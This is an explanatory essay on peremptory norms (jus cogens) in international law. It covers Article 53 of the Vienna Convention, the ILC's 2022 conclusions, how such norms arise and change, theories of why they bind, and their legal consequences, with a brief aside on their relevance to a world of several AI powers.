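# Peremptory norms of international law: entrenched rules without a world government

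## What is a peremptory norm?

A peremptory norm, also known by the Latin name *jus cogens* ("compelling law"), is a rule of international law that states may not set aside, even by agreement among themselves. The bans on genocide, slavery and torture are the usual examples. Two states can usually sign a treaty that replaces other rules of international law in their dealings with each other, as long as they respect the rights of other states. But a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, much as a contract to commit a murder is void in domestic law.

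No world government makes, interprets or enforces these rules. The states that must obey them do all three, which could make the rules meaningless. Whether it does depends a good deal on how international law ordinarily works.

### Law without a legislature

States make most international law either by treaty or by custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties, sets out the rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. Article 26 requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. Under article 34, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent, so a government can stay out of a treaty it dislikes.

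Customary international law is harder to avoid. It consists of unwritten rules that form when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. These rules bind even states that never signed a treaty, and a treaty rule can become custom and bind states outside the treaty. However, a state that consistently objects while an ordinary customary rule is forming (a "persistent objector") is not bound by it.

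The United Nations has organs that resemble the branches of a government but lack the powers to act as one. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, which can make recommendations but has no general power to legislate. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, decides disputes between states only if those states have consented, whether through a treaty clause, a standing declaration or an agreement for the single case. The Security Council comes closest to an executive. When it finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member. But five of its fifteen members hold permanent seats (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and any of the five can veto such decisions. The Council therefore cannot use these powers against one of them, or against a state that one of them chooses to protect.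 It also has no police force and relies on soldiers volunteered by states.

The international legal system relies on consent throughout. States choose which treaties to join and whether to accept the Court's jurisdiction, and five states can veto enforcement. A rule that a state cannot contract out of, even with another state's agreement, is unusual in such a system.

### Article 53, phrase by phrase

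The standard definition is in article 53 of the Vienna Convention. Under the article's first sentence, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. The definition comes next, and nearly every phrase in it matters.

A peremptory norm has to be a "norm of general international law". The main modern guide to the subject is *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), by the International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law. It uses a phrase from the ICJ to explain "general", saying that such norms "must have equal force for all members of the international community". A rule that holds only between two neighbours or within one region does not qualify.

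The norm must also be "accepted and recognized by the international community of States as a whole". Only states' acceptance counts, though firms, churches and campaigners may shape opinion. The International Law Commission interprets "as a whole" to require a very large and representative majority, so a single state cannot block a norm. These states must accept that the norm has special status, as well as that it is law.

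A peremptory norm is one "from which no derogation is permitted", meaning that no agreement or other legal act can set it aside between those concerned. Only "a subsequent norm of general international law having the same character" can modify it. States can therefore replace a peremptory norm, but only with another rule that the community of states also accepts as peremptory.

Strictly, article 53 defines the term only for the purposes of the Convention. Courts and governments have long used the definition outside the Convention too, and the ILC dropped the limiting words when it adopted the text.

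The definition also contains no list of norms and no standard of moral gravity, so a norm is peremptory because states accept it as peremptory. An Italian delegate at the United Nations once called this tautological, which is fair. The ILC tried to add some substance by saying that peremptory norms reflect and protect fundamental values, apply universally and rank above other rules, but it said that these features describe the norms and cannot replace evidence that states have accepted them. Some scholars would drop part of this description. Robert Kolb, whom the ILC cites as a dissenter, thinks that describing rules as higher or lower causes confusion and that lawyers should focus on the fact that agreements that conflict with peremptory norms are void.

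### Derogation and breach

If two states sign a treaty to trade slaves, they are trying to derogate from the ban on slavery, which means making lawful between themselves what the ban forbids. Because the ban is peremptory, the treaty has no legal force from the day they sign it. Neither government can hold the other to a delivery, and the ban still applies to both.

Now suppose a state signs no treaty, and its laws forbid slavery and its diplomats condemn it, but its police ignore landowners who keep people in bondage. The state has violated the rule, which remains in force, and other states may hold it responsible. Even the secrecy supports the rule, since a government that hides slavery is behaving as though the ban applies to it.

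States may derogate from an ordinary rule, which means agreeing to set it aside between themselves. On the high seas, for example, custom leaves the policing of a merchant ship to the state whose flag it flies. Two states may still agree to let their navies stop and search each other's ships, and Britain made such treaties in the nineteenth century to catch slave traders. Those treaties were valid even though they departed from custom.

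Most arguments about whether peremptory norms "work" go wrong if they confuse derogation, which is opting out of a rule, with breach, which is breaking it. A peremptory norm is protected against derogation, but states may still breach it. Critics confuse the two when they conclude from the prevalence of torture that the ban on it cannot really be peremptory. The law against murder likewise remains in force even though murder is common. Lawyers more often make the opposite mistake. They establish that no state may opt out of a rule and then write as if the conduct would therefore stop. The remedies also differ, since treating a treaty as void takes little effort and no military force, while stopping a massacre may take many soldiers.

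Most peremptory norms rest on custom, which depends on what states do and accept as law. If enough states broke a norm while openly claiming a right to do so, their breaches could eventually weaken the norm itself. A breach that a government denies or excuses as an exception does much less to weaken it.

### Three questions about entrenchment

An entrenched rule is harder to change or set aside than an ordinary one. National constitutions routinely entrench rules. The United States Congress can repeal a statute by simple majority, but amending the Constitution usually takes two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states. Germany's constitution does not allow some principles, including human dignity, to be amended at all.

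Calling a norm "peremptory" raises three separate questions: whether anyone can lawfully change it, whether those bound by it obey, and who responds when they don't. People in a working constitutional state seldom need to separate these questions, because the courts that can strike down an unlawful act also rule on violations, and officials carry out the rulings. There is no such system of courts and officials between states, so a rule can, for example, be well protected from change but poorly enforced.

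Peremptory norms are about as entrenched against lawful change as rules get. Only the community of states as a whole can alter one. In practice, obedience varies by norm and by state. Responding to violations is left to other states, which can act through the Security Council if there is no veto and otherwise have to act on their own. Someone who calls the ban on aggression "entrenched" is usually right that it is hard to change lawfully, but may not have shown that states obey it or that others respond when it is violated.

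### From Versailles to the 2022 conclusions

Natural lawyers had written for centuries about limits on what rulers may agree to. But *jus cogens* became prominent as a term of international law among German-speaking lawyers between the wars, as Lange (2018) shows in *Challenging the Paris Peace Treaties, State Sovereignty, and Western-Dominated International Law*. Many of these lawyers wanted to get rid of the peace treaties that followed the First World War. The most influential was Alfred Verdross, a professor in Vienna. In March 1935 Hitler reintroduced military service in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles, and the Council of the League of Nations condemned the move. Verdross replied that the treaty was void, partly because it left Germany unable to defend itself.

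In 1937 Verdross made the general case to American readers in an article called "Forbidden Treaties in International Law". He argued that every state has moral tasks, such as keeping order and defending its people from attack, and that a treaty is void if it prevents a state from performing them. One of his examples was a treaty that leaves a state with too small an army to defend itself. Lange reads even this more academic article as an after-the-fact justification of Hitler's policy. Verdross also sincerely believed in natural law, and the two motives evidently coexisted without much conflict.

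In the same year, the British lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht warned that a doctrine of immoral treaties invited lawbreakers to release themselves from their obligations. The objection is still a good one, because a rule that cancels treaties is open to abuse unless there is a reliable way to decide what falls under it.

After the war Lauterpacht came to accept a version of the doctrine. As the ILC's special rapporteur on treaties (the member who prepares the drafts), he proposed in 1953 that a treaty should be void if performing it would violate overriding principles of international law and if the ICJ had declared as much. His successor, Gerald Fitzmaurice, brought in the term *jus cogens* in 1958. His examples included a treaty in which two states conspire to commit aggression. By then the doctrine was gaining supporters with different purposes. Soviet lawyers hoped to use it against the NATO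 treaty, and many newly independent states saw it as a way out of rules that colonial powers had written.

States debated Article 53 at the Vienna conference of 1968–69, which negotiated the Convention. A French delegate complained that the article would sow "seeds of insecurity" and force norms on states against their will. The British representative doubted that states would ever agree on which norms had this status. Western governments in particular pressed for the ICJ to have a role in deciding such disputes, as a guard against abuse. The article passed by 87 votes to 8, with 12 abstentions. Australia, Belgium, France, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Monaco, Switzerland and Turkey voted against it. Because of the article, France later cast the only vote against the whole Convention. Until then, *jus cogens* had appeared mostly in academic writing. The commentary chapter *Article 53* treats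 the article's adoption as the moment when the idea entered positive law, the law that states have made.

The ICJ moved more slowly. In 1966 it rejected a challenge by Ethiopia and Liberia to apartheid in South West Africa (now Namibia), ruling that neither had a legal interest of its own in the matter. But four years later, in *Barcelona Traction*, a dispute between Belgium and Spain over shareholders in a bankrupt electricity company, the court remarked in passing that a state owes some obligations to the international community as a whole, so every state has a legal interest in them. Its examples were the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all". The term concerns who may complain of a violation, whereas peremptory status concerns whether states may set the rule aside, though the examples largely overlap.

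For decades afterwards the Court preferred this vocabulary and avoided endorsing *jus cogens* by name. In *A Reluctant Guardian*, Gleider Hernández, a former clerk at the Court, describes its handling of both concepts as reticent. The change came in 2006, when the Court ruled on a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Rwanda in 2002. The judges accepted that the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, as entrenched against lawful change as any rule, but held that this status "cannot of itself provide a basis for the jurisdiction of the Court". Rwanda had not consented, so the Court did not hear the case.

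The ILC took up the subject in 2015, with the South African jurist Dire Tladi as special rapporteur, and finished in 2022 with 23 conclusions and a long commentary. The text is guidance and binds nobody. The General Assembly took note of it in 2023, which in United Nations usage means neither approval nor rejection. An annex lists eight norms, which the ILC collected from its own earlier work without testing them against its new criteria, and which it did not try to define. With a short gloss on each, they are:

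- the ban on aggression, roughly a state's unlawful use of armed force against another state;
- the ban on genocide, meaning acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group;
- the ban on crimes against humanity, such as murder or deportation in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians;
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, which among other things forbids attacks on civilians;
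- the ban on racial discrimination and apartheid;
- the ban on slavery;
- the ban on torture;
- the right of self-determination, by which a people decides its own political status.

The list of peremptory norms is open-ended, and lawyers disagree about which norms belong on it. It is also very short compared with the rest of international law. States remain free to make agreements about trade, borders, fishing, arms and most other matters, as long as those agreements don't conflict with these few prohibitions.

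That shape interests people who think about a world with several AI powers, meaning states that, together with the firms they host, control AI systems strong enough to shift the balance of power between states. These powers might agree on very little, and none would accept another as its ruler, but they could still want a small set of prohibitions that binds them all while everything else stays open to change. Peremptory norms are an attempt, under way since 1969, to set such prohibitions for nearly two hundred states with no common ruler.

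## How does a norm become peremptory, and can it be changed?

The International Law Commission drew two conditions from the definition in article 53. A rule must first be general international law, and a very large and representative majority of states must then also accept it as peremptory. Anyone who claims that a norm is peremptory has to prove both.

### The two-step test

Most candidate norms meet the first condition because they are customary international law. The ILC says that treaty provisions and general principles of law (principles that national legal systems share, such as good faith) may also meet it, but concedes that little practice supports either. A treaty seldom qualifies by itself, but it may record an existing custom, help an emerging one become established, or set a rule that states outside the treaty later follow as law.

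The second condition is that states believe no agreement could release them from the norm. One has to show this in addition to the belief required for ordinary custom, which is that the law requires the practice. States can hold the belief required for ordinary custom and still think they can agree to depart from the rule. For example, they treated the custom on policing merchant ships as law but still contracted out of it.

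Article 53 allows another reading, in which "accepted and recognized" modifies "general international law", and the bans on derogation and on ordinary modification are separate tests of whether a norm is peremptory. The ILC rejected this reading. General international law is already generally accepted, so "accepted and recognized" would add nothing. And a norm is immune from derogation because it is peremptory, so immunity is a poor test of whether it is peremptory.

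A claim that a norm is peremptory can fail because the norm is not even customary law. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a prisoner on death row in Ohio argued that a peremptory norm forbade the death penalty. The federal appeals court answered that abolition was not customary law, so it could not be peremptory. Only 61 countries, about 32 per cent, had abolished the penalty completely.

In 2012 the ICJ held that the ban on torture was part of customary law and had become peremptory. Belgium had asked it to make Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. The Court cited widespread practice, a series of human rights instruments, the domestic law of almost all states, and the fact that governments and international bodies regularly denounce torture. This is excellent evidence that states forbid torture, but weaker evidence that they think two states could not agree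 to permit it, which is what the second step requires. Probably no state would condemn torture everywhere, by anyone, while keeping a right to contract out of the ban. That inference would be much less safe for a rule whose violation shocks people less.

### Whose acceptance counts

Almost anything that reveals a state's view can serve as evidence, including public statements, diplomatic letters, government legal opinions, constitutions, statutes, court rulings, and votes at the United Nations. Even a bare assertion by a government carries some weight, but no single item settles the matter. A treaty weighs more if nearly every state has ratified it without reservations, and a resolution weighs less if many states abstained or qualified their support when explaining their votes. The ILC treats the judgments of international courts and the writings of scholars only as aids to finding acceptance,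 because international judges and scholars don't speak for states. The rulings of national courts can be both an aid and direct evidence of acceptance, since a national court is an organ of its state.

The majority of states that must accept a norm as peremptory has no fixed size. The ILC says that a simple majority is too small, that counting states is the wrong method, and that acceptance must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. Its 1966 draft did not require acceptance. States added that requirement at the Vienna conference, where the chair of the drafting committee explained that a very large majority would be enough. If unanimity had been required, South Africa could have blocked the ban on apartheid.

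It is less clear how strictly anyone applies the test. In *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law*, Tladi recalls a 2021 exchange with the president of the ICJ. He suggested that the standard test for custom, which requires practice and acceptance as law, rested on the Court's own judgments and not on what states do. The president defended the test but said that people who apply it mechanically almost always conclude that no customary rule exists, because the evidence is so hard to find. Identifying a customary rule therefore takes a good deal of judgment, even before anyone asks whether the rule is peremptory.

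### The state that kept objecting

A peremptory norm binds persistent objectors, even those that objected before the rule became peremptory. According to the ILC, an objection protects a state while the rule is ordinary custom, but that protection "falls away" once the community of states accepts the rule as peremptory.

Nevada sentenced Michael Domingues to death for murders he committed at sixteen. In 2002 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a regional body whose findings the United States treats as recommendations, considered whether international law forbade the sentence. In response to the argument that the United States was exempt because it had persistently objected to such a ban, the commission found that the ban on executing people for crimes committed as children had become peremptory. It said that peremptory norms bind states "irrespective of protest, recognition or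 acquiescence". The finding did not lead Nevada to lift the sentence. The United States Supreme Court ended such executions three years later, on the basis of the American constitution.

The ILC derives the rule from the fact that peremptory norms apply universally and rank above other law. A plainer justification is that an exemption for objectors would let a single state opt out of a norm that two states cannot set aside by treaty.

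Objections still matter if several states raise them early. There may be too few objectors to stop a custom from forming but enough to keep it from becoming peremptory, because they show that no very large and representative majority of states regards it as such. A state that objects alone can only delay when the norm binds it.

### An attempt to repeal the ban on torture

If forty governments wanted to torture terrorism suspects lawfully, their obvious first step would be a treaty among themselves, but article 53 would make it void.

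So the forty governments try to change the rule through custom. Customary law changes when a state does something that existing law doesn't support and claims a right to do it, and other states copy it until the conduct becomes law. In 1945 President Truman claimed for the United States the oil and minerals under the continental shelf, well beyond its territorial waters. Other coastal states made similar claims, and by 1958 a treaty recognised them. Following this example, the forty governments torture openly, pass statutes that authorise torture and defend it at the United Nations. Suppose a hundred more governments join them.

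If 140 states tortured prisoners and called it lawful, their practice and acceptance of it as law would be enough to create an ordinary customary rule. But under the ILC's conclusion 14, a customary rule does not come into existence if it would conflict with an existing peremptory norm, even when both elements are present. All 140 states would therefore be in breach of the prohibition of torture.

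Only a new peremptory norm can displace the ban on torture. A rule must be general international law before it can become peremptory, and a rule permitting torture cannot become general international law while the ban is in force. Kleinlein, in *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*, identifies this first step as the difficult one, because the new rule would have to develop in conflict with a norm that can override it.

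The ILC left modification out of its conclusions, but its commentary explains how a peremptory norm could be modified. The new practice, its acceptance as law and its acceptance as peremptory must all be present at the same time. This solves the logical problem, but modification would still be very hard in practice, because most of the world would have to move from one absolute rule to a contrary one with no lawful stage in between. Kleinlein notes that some scholars consider a change through custom "hardly conceivable".

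In the 1960s the ILC thought a peremptory norm would most likely be changed by a treaty that nearly every state joined. This route raises a similar puzzle, because a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void at its conclusion. It could succeed only if concluding it also removed the norm that would have made it void. Kleinlein reports the argument that if a large majority of states joined such a treaty, one would have to assume that they meant to change the old law. That seems right, since it would be strange to tell 180 governments that they had failed to express the will of the community of states. But then the size of the majority determines whether the norm changes, and the requirement of a new norm "having the same character" adds little.

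A peremptory norm permitting torture would also stop states from bargaining that permission away, so a promise between two states not to torture would be void. Hardly any government that wanted freedom to torture would want that. It is easier to imagine a narrower ban that forbids torture except when an interrogator believes that a bomb is about to go off. The narrower ban could itself be peremptory, and states could still agree on stricter rules among themselves. If a peremptory norm is ever narrowed by the formal route, it will probably be through an exception like this.

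The forty governments have two other options that don't require a replacement norm. One is to leave the ban alone and argue about what "torture" means. Kleinlein points out that Article 53 does not prevent a change of interpretation, and gives the American "war on terror" as an example. The United States raised the threshold for what it would call torture and added a requirement of specific intent, which allowed it to argue that hurting a prisoner to save lives was not legally torture. Britain and Israel, among others, also combined a revised definition with possible justifications for cruelty short of torture. Kleinlein proposes a presumption against such changes, but leaves open how it would work in practice. In one version, a new reading would need wider acceptance the further it departs from the established one.

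Or they can persuade other states to stop regarding the ban as peremptory. If enough did so, the norm would no longer fit the definition in article 53 and would, on Kleinlein's reading, lose its special status. It would then be an ordinary customary ban, which state practice could weaken over time. Neither the Vienna Convention nor the ILC specifies how many states would have to change their view. If a norm needs a very large and representative majority both to become and to remain peremptory, a large minority concentrated in one or two regions might be enough to end that status.

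### Can the floor only rise?

Adding a peremptory norm avoids this trouble. If no existing peremptory norm protects a practice, a ban on it can form slowly as ordinary custom, through treaties among willing states and through imitation. States may then come to regard the ban as peremptory, which ends conflicting treaties and displaces conflicting custom to the extent of the conflict. The ban on slavery developed in roughly this way. In 1825 the United States Supreme Court still held that the slave trade did not violate the law of nations.

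The ILC accepts that a norm can also lose its peremptory status in principle, but sets a "very high" threshold. Some members of the Commission thought peremptory norms could not be modified at all. Tladi, in *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms*, reproduces the definition he first proposed as special rapporteur, which permitted "no modification, derogation or abrogation" of such norms. Read literally, that definition would have ruled out any change. The Commission kept the wording of article 53, which allows for change.

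It is less clear whether the threshold itself keeps these norms in place. Tladi thinks it partly explains why the ban on the use of force has been stable. Some governments and scholars have long wanted to widen the exceptions to that ban, so that a state could strike armed groups on another state's territory or intervene to stop atrocities, and he thinks peremptory status makes this harder. But many states oppose these changes, and their opposition would also count against a new rule of ordinary custom. Kleinlein compares the two thresholds and finds that they differ less than lawyers suppose. Ordinary custom also requires widespread and representative support, and nobody has explained how much larger a "very large" majority has to be.

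The lack of lawful intermediate steps is probably a bigger obstacle to changing a peremptory norm than the number of states that must agree. When states contract out of an ordinary rule, their treaties count as practice, and enough practice can produce a new rule. Tladi describes this as one of the main ways international law adapts. Treaties that contract out of a peremptory norm are void, and practice contrary to it is a breach, so states that want to change the norm cannot build up lawful precedents and remain in breach if they act against it before nearly all other states agree.

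The high threshold also keeps deserving norms out. Tladi thinks the ban on gender discrimination and some rules protecting the environment should be peremptory, and that the difficulty of the test has kept states from acknowledging them as such. He contrasts them with the ban on piracy, which he says owes its acknowledged status mainly to history. Which norms belong on the ILC's own list is also disputed. Adding a peremptory norm is therefore easier than removing one, but still difficult.

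### A clause that parliament cannot amend

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contains the best-known domestic counterpart to a peremptory norm. Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law with two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. But Article 79(3), which lawyers call the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into federal states, their participation in principle in legislation, or the principles in articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the separation of powers.

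On paper, the German clause is stricter than article 53, which lets states replace a peremptory norm. But under article 146, the Basic Law itself ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would also bind that new constitution. In either case, the clause restrains parliament in the name of the people, who are distinct from it. International law has no such separation. The same states, acting in greater or smaller numbers, make both ordinary law and peremptory norms, and only they could abandon those norms.

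The procedures differ too. When the German parliament amends the constitution, it votes on a known day and the new text is published. No one calls a vote to modify a peremptory norm, so lawyers would have to infer the change from speeches, statutes and conduct, and they could disagree for decades about whether it had happened.

Germany also has a court that can enforce its eternity clause. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates article 79(3), though it has never done so and has sometimes read the clause narrowly. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that replaced court review of secret surveillance with review by a body appointed by parliament. Three judges dissented because they thought the clause forbade this. Still, any German government drafting an amendment has to consider whether the Court would strike it down. India's constitution has no eternity clause,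 but since 1973 its Supreme Court has held that parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure", and it has struck down several amendments on that ground. A determined court can evidently do more to entrench rules than careful wording can. Peremptory norms have fairly careful wording, but no court has that kind of power to protect them.

### Why would it bind a state that never agreed?

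The ILC declined to choose among these theories. According to Tladi, its job was to set out the law on the basis of practice, not to settle debates in legal theory. The theories still matter because they imply different outcomes if most states change their minds about a norm.

Natural lawyers hold that some acts are wrong whatever states think, and that peremptory norms express this in law. Mary Ellen O'Connell makes a claim of this kind about the law against war. Parmar and Verma (2025), in *Positivism's Eschewal of Naturalism in Jus Cogens*, argue that courts and the ILC have narrowed a moral idea to fit legal positivism, the view that law consists of what lawmakers have made, whatever its moral worth. They say that because a norm now needs proof that states accept it, governments that resist a norm can keep their own conduct from counting as a violation. They also defend the vagueness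 of *jus cogens* as a source of flexibility. If a majority came to favour torture, a natural lawyer would say the majority was mistaken and the ban remained.

This account easily explains why a norm binds a state that never agreed to it, because the account doesn't depend on consent. It has more trouble explaining why article 53 allows states to modify the norms. It is also vague enough for people to use in support of their own side. Verdross, for example, used natural law to argue that Germany could disregard the Treaty of Versailles.

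On the consent theory, states are bound because they agreed to be. That cannot be literally true of a persistent objector, so defenders argue that each state, by taking part in the international legal system, accepts the rule that a very large majority may create norms for all. But France voted against the Vienna Convention because of that rule and has never joined the Convention, and dozens of states gained independence after the system was in place. It is hard to say when these states agreed to the rule. The theory also implies that a norm lapses if the majority changes its mind, and it gives no one grounds to object.

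One can base peremptory norms on a hypothetical agreement instead of actual consent. *Political Constructivism and Reasoning about Peremptory Norms of International Law* (Costelloe, 2011) explores whether social-contract theory can explain why a norm is of fundamental importance to the international community. Such theories derive principles from what reasonable parties would accept under fair conditions. Because this agreement is hypothetical, it does not lapse when governments change their minds, but no one has signed it either.

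In *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (2009), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that a state has authority only as a fiduciary for the people it governs. A fiduciary holds power over another person's affairs and must use it on that person's behalf, as a guardian does for a child. States hold this kind of power over everyone they govern, though most of those people never individually agreed to it. On this view, sovereignty does not include a right to enslave people, so a government cannot exempt itself from the ban on slavery by objecting to it. Nor could most states lift the ban by changing their minds, because fiduciaries cannot authorize one another to abuse the people in their care.

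The theory fits torture and slavery within a state very well. It fits aggression less well, because the victims are mostly another state's people. Their later book, *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), responds that states also hold their powers in trust for humanity as a whole. This extends the theory to aggression, but it makes the trust so wide that it becomes harder to explain why only a few duties are peremptory.

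Haque (2022), in *Peremptory Norms and Fundamental Values*, tries to keep the moral content of peremptory norms without abandoning positivism. He argues that people made these norms to reflect and protect the fundamental values of the international community, and that states may not derogate from them because derogation would defeat that purpose. He thinks the ILC leans towards the reverse order, in which the ban on derogation comes first and explains everything else. The order matters if support declines. A norm stops being peremptory on the formal view once states no longer accept it as peremptory, but on Haque's view one could still argue about whether the community's values had really changed or governments had just found them inconvenient. The ILC gives that argument some room by saying that fundamental values may evolve and that actors other than states help to form them.

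Jean d'Aspremont doubts that the search for a foundation can succeed. In *Jus Cogens as a Social Construct Without Pedigree* (2016), he argues that international lawyers created the doctrine and sustain it by using it, and that their attempts to trace it to a recognised source of law have failed. On this view, if governments changed their minds, the doctrine's survival would depend on whether judges, legal advisers and scholars kept arguing as before. It might outlast the support of most governments for a while, or lawyers might abandon it before any government renounced it. D'Aspremont describes the doctrine's history well, including the decades when it existed mainly in books. But he explains why lawyers will tell a government that it must obey without giving the government a reason to do so.

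The moral theories are harder to defend if the majority's change of mind is real and lasting. Suppose that nearly every state permitted torture by statute, that courts applied the statutes, and that no government protested. One could still say that the states had done something terrible and had no right to do it. But anyone who said that international law still forbade torture would be using "law" to mean something that no state or court upheld. The theories are more useful while support for a norm is only slipping, because its remaining defenders can use them to argue for the norm without showing that most states agree.

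### Weil's objection to ranking norms

The French lawyer Prosper Weil thought it was a mistake to rank some rules of international law above others. In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983), he argued that international law exists to let states with different beliefs live side by side and cooperate, and that it can do this because it is neutral between them and its rules bind equally. Once lawyers rank rules by the importance of the values behind them, somebody has to decide whose values count. In theory the international community decides, but Weil feared that in practice a group of states would speak in its name and impose norms on the rest. He also worried that creating a higher class of rules would make the others look optional.

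John Tasioulas replied in *In Defence of Relative Normativity* (1996) that a law devoted to peaceful coexistence already serves a value, and that states have since built others into it, including human rights. Weil's neutrality is therefore one choice among several and needs its own defence. Robert Kolb proposes keeping the rule that treaties conflicting with peremptory norms are void, but no longer describing those norms as higher in rank. This would partly address Weil's objection, although a dissenting state would still be bound.

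The test for peremptory status also offers some protection against the takeover that Weil feared. Support has to come from different regions and legal systems, so a bloc of similar governments is not enough. The second step depends on what states accept and does not separately require practice. Kleinlein observes that this gives more influence to states with few means of engaging in the relevant practice, and less to powerful ones. Peremptory norms also have not multiplied as Weil's argument might suggest, and Tladi complains that too few have been recognized.

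Weil's worry about majorities holds up better, because it applies to weakening peremptory norms as well as to strengthening them. If a very large majority can bind a dissenting state to a new prohibition, by the same reasoning it can bind that state to a weaker one. A government that wanted to keep the full ban on torture would then be the persistent objector, and its objection would not preserve the old norm. It could still refuse to torture anyone and make treaties with like-minded states, but it could no longer tell other states that they had no power to agree to anything less than the full ban.

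## What follows in law from a conflict with a peremptory norm?

The International Law Commission's conclusions 10 to 19 set out legal consequences. Under most of them, states and international organisations cannot create an obligation that conflicts with a peremptory norm. The last three concern states that break such a norm.

### A treaty with one bad clause

Suppose two neighbouring states sign a treaty on tariffs, river traffic and the return of runaway forced labourers. The labour clause conflicts with the ban on slavery, so the whole treaty is void, including its terms on tariffs and river traffic. Courts often remove an unlawful term from a domestic contract and enforce the rest, but the Vienna Convention does not allow this for a treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm from the start. The rule does little harm to honest governments, since they can sign the rest of the treaty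 again without the clause.

The two governments must also undo, as far as possible, whatever they did in reliance on the labour clause. They would have to free the people they had sent back, but they would not have to refund the tariffs, because the ILC limits this duty to acts that relied on the conflicting provision.

The rules are milder for a treaty that was lawful when states signed it and conflicts only with a norm that emerged later. The treaty becomes void from the date of the new norm, but what the parties did before then stays valid. They can keep the rest of the treaty if it works without the conflicting clause, the clause was not essential to their consent, and continuing to perform the rest would not be unjust. They also keep rights they acquired earlier, unless keeping them would itself violate the new norm. For example, a government that had lawfully acquired slaves under an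 old treaty could not continue to hold them.

Other legal acts fail in the same way. A state that joins a treaty against torture may attach a reservation (a statement that it does not accept some provision), but the peremptory ban still applies to it. A reservation can also be invalid when the treaty right it limits is not peremptory. The ILC's example is a reservation that denies one racial group the right to education. Public promises can bind a state too, as the ICJ held in 1974 about French statements on nuclear testing. But even a president's formal promise to join a neighbour's war of aggression creates no obligation.

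### When the Security Council gives the order

Under conclusion 16, a binding decision of an international organisation creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm. The text does not name the Security Council, but the commentary says that the rule covers it. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives members' Charter obligations, including the duty to carry out the Council's decisions, priority over their other treaty obligations. The ILC reasons that this priority does not apply to a decision that conflicts with a peremptory norm, because such a decision creates no obligation in the first place.

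Three of the Council's permanent members have resisted the idea or urged caution. Britain said that no state practice supported a right to disobey the Council on this ground, Russia feared that the conclusion could undermine the Council's work, and the United States advised against general pronouncements. Switzerland, Qatar and the Nordic countries, among others, have said that peremptory norms do limit the Council. The ILC thinks an openly conflicting resolution "highly unlikely" and wants states to look for a compatible reading before they claim a conflict.

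In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets, as the Council's resolutions required. Kadi challenged the freeze in the European courts. The EU's Court of First Instance ruled in 2005 that it could not review the resolutions under European law but could check them against peremptory norms. It found no violation, partly because the sanctions allowed exceptions for basic living expenses. On appeal in 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi, relying on the EU's own protection of fundamental rights. It did not address peremptory norms.

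Switzerland's highest court reasoned similarly in 2007 in the case of Youssef Nada, another man on the sanctions list. It said that peremptory norms limit the duty to apply Council resolutions, but it upheld the sanctions, so both courts claimed a power that they did not need to use. Kadi's eventual success also shows how little peremptory norms offer someone in his position. He complained about property and a fair hearing, which ordinary rights law protects much more fully than peremptory norms, a short list of bans on atrocities.

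### After a breach

When a state breaks a peremptory norm, conclusion 17 gives every other state standing to complain. The Gambia, in West Africa, sued Myanmar in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya minority, and the ICJ confirmed in 2022 that it could do so even though the alleged genocide had not specially affected it. That case rested on duties that the Genocide Convention's members owe one another, but the ILC applies the same principle to duties owed to all states. A state in the Gambia's position can demand that the violator stop, promise not to repeat the violation, and compensate the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

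International law normally excuses a breach in some circumstances, for example if the injured state consented or if the act was the only way to avert a grave danger (the plea of "necessity"). Under conclusion 18, none of these excuses is available for a breach of a peremptory norm. A state cannot, for instance, justify genocide as a response to another genocide. The rule has affected at least one case, *von Pezold v. Zimbabwe* (2015), brought by landowners whose farms the government had seized. The investment tribunal relied on the ILC's earlier version of the rule when it refused to let Zimbabwe plead necessity for racial discrimination. However, it described the ban on discrimination as an obligation owed to all states and did not call it peremptory.

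If the breach is serious, which means a gross or systematic failure to obey the norm, conclusion 19 imposes duties on every other state:

- to cooperate, by lawful means, to bring the breach to an end;
- to withhold recognition, so that no state treats the resulting situation as lawful;
- to withhold aid that would help maintain that situation.

The duty to cooperate is the most demanding and the newest. In 2001 the ILC doubted whether it was part of customary law, but by 2022 it considered the duty established, based largely on ICJ advisory opinions and a few other rulings. The ILC prefers collective action, especially through the United Nations. If an international organisation has discretion to act against a serious breach, its members must try to get it to act. The commentary does not specify what this means for a permanent member of the Security Council about to cast a veto, though it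 cites a scholar who argues for a responsibility not to veto. The duty does not allow a state to break other rules, for example by invading the violator without authority.

The other two duties require only restraint, and they have limits meant to protect ordinary people. When the ICJ told states in 1971 not to recognise South Africa's rule over Namibia, it made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, so that Namibians would not suffer for South Africa's breach.

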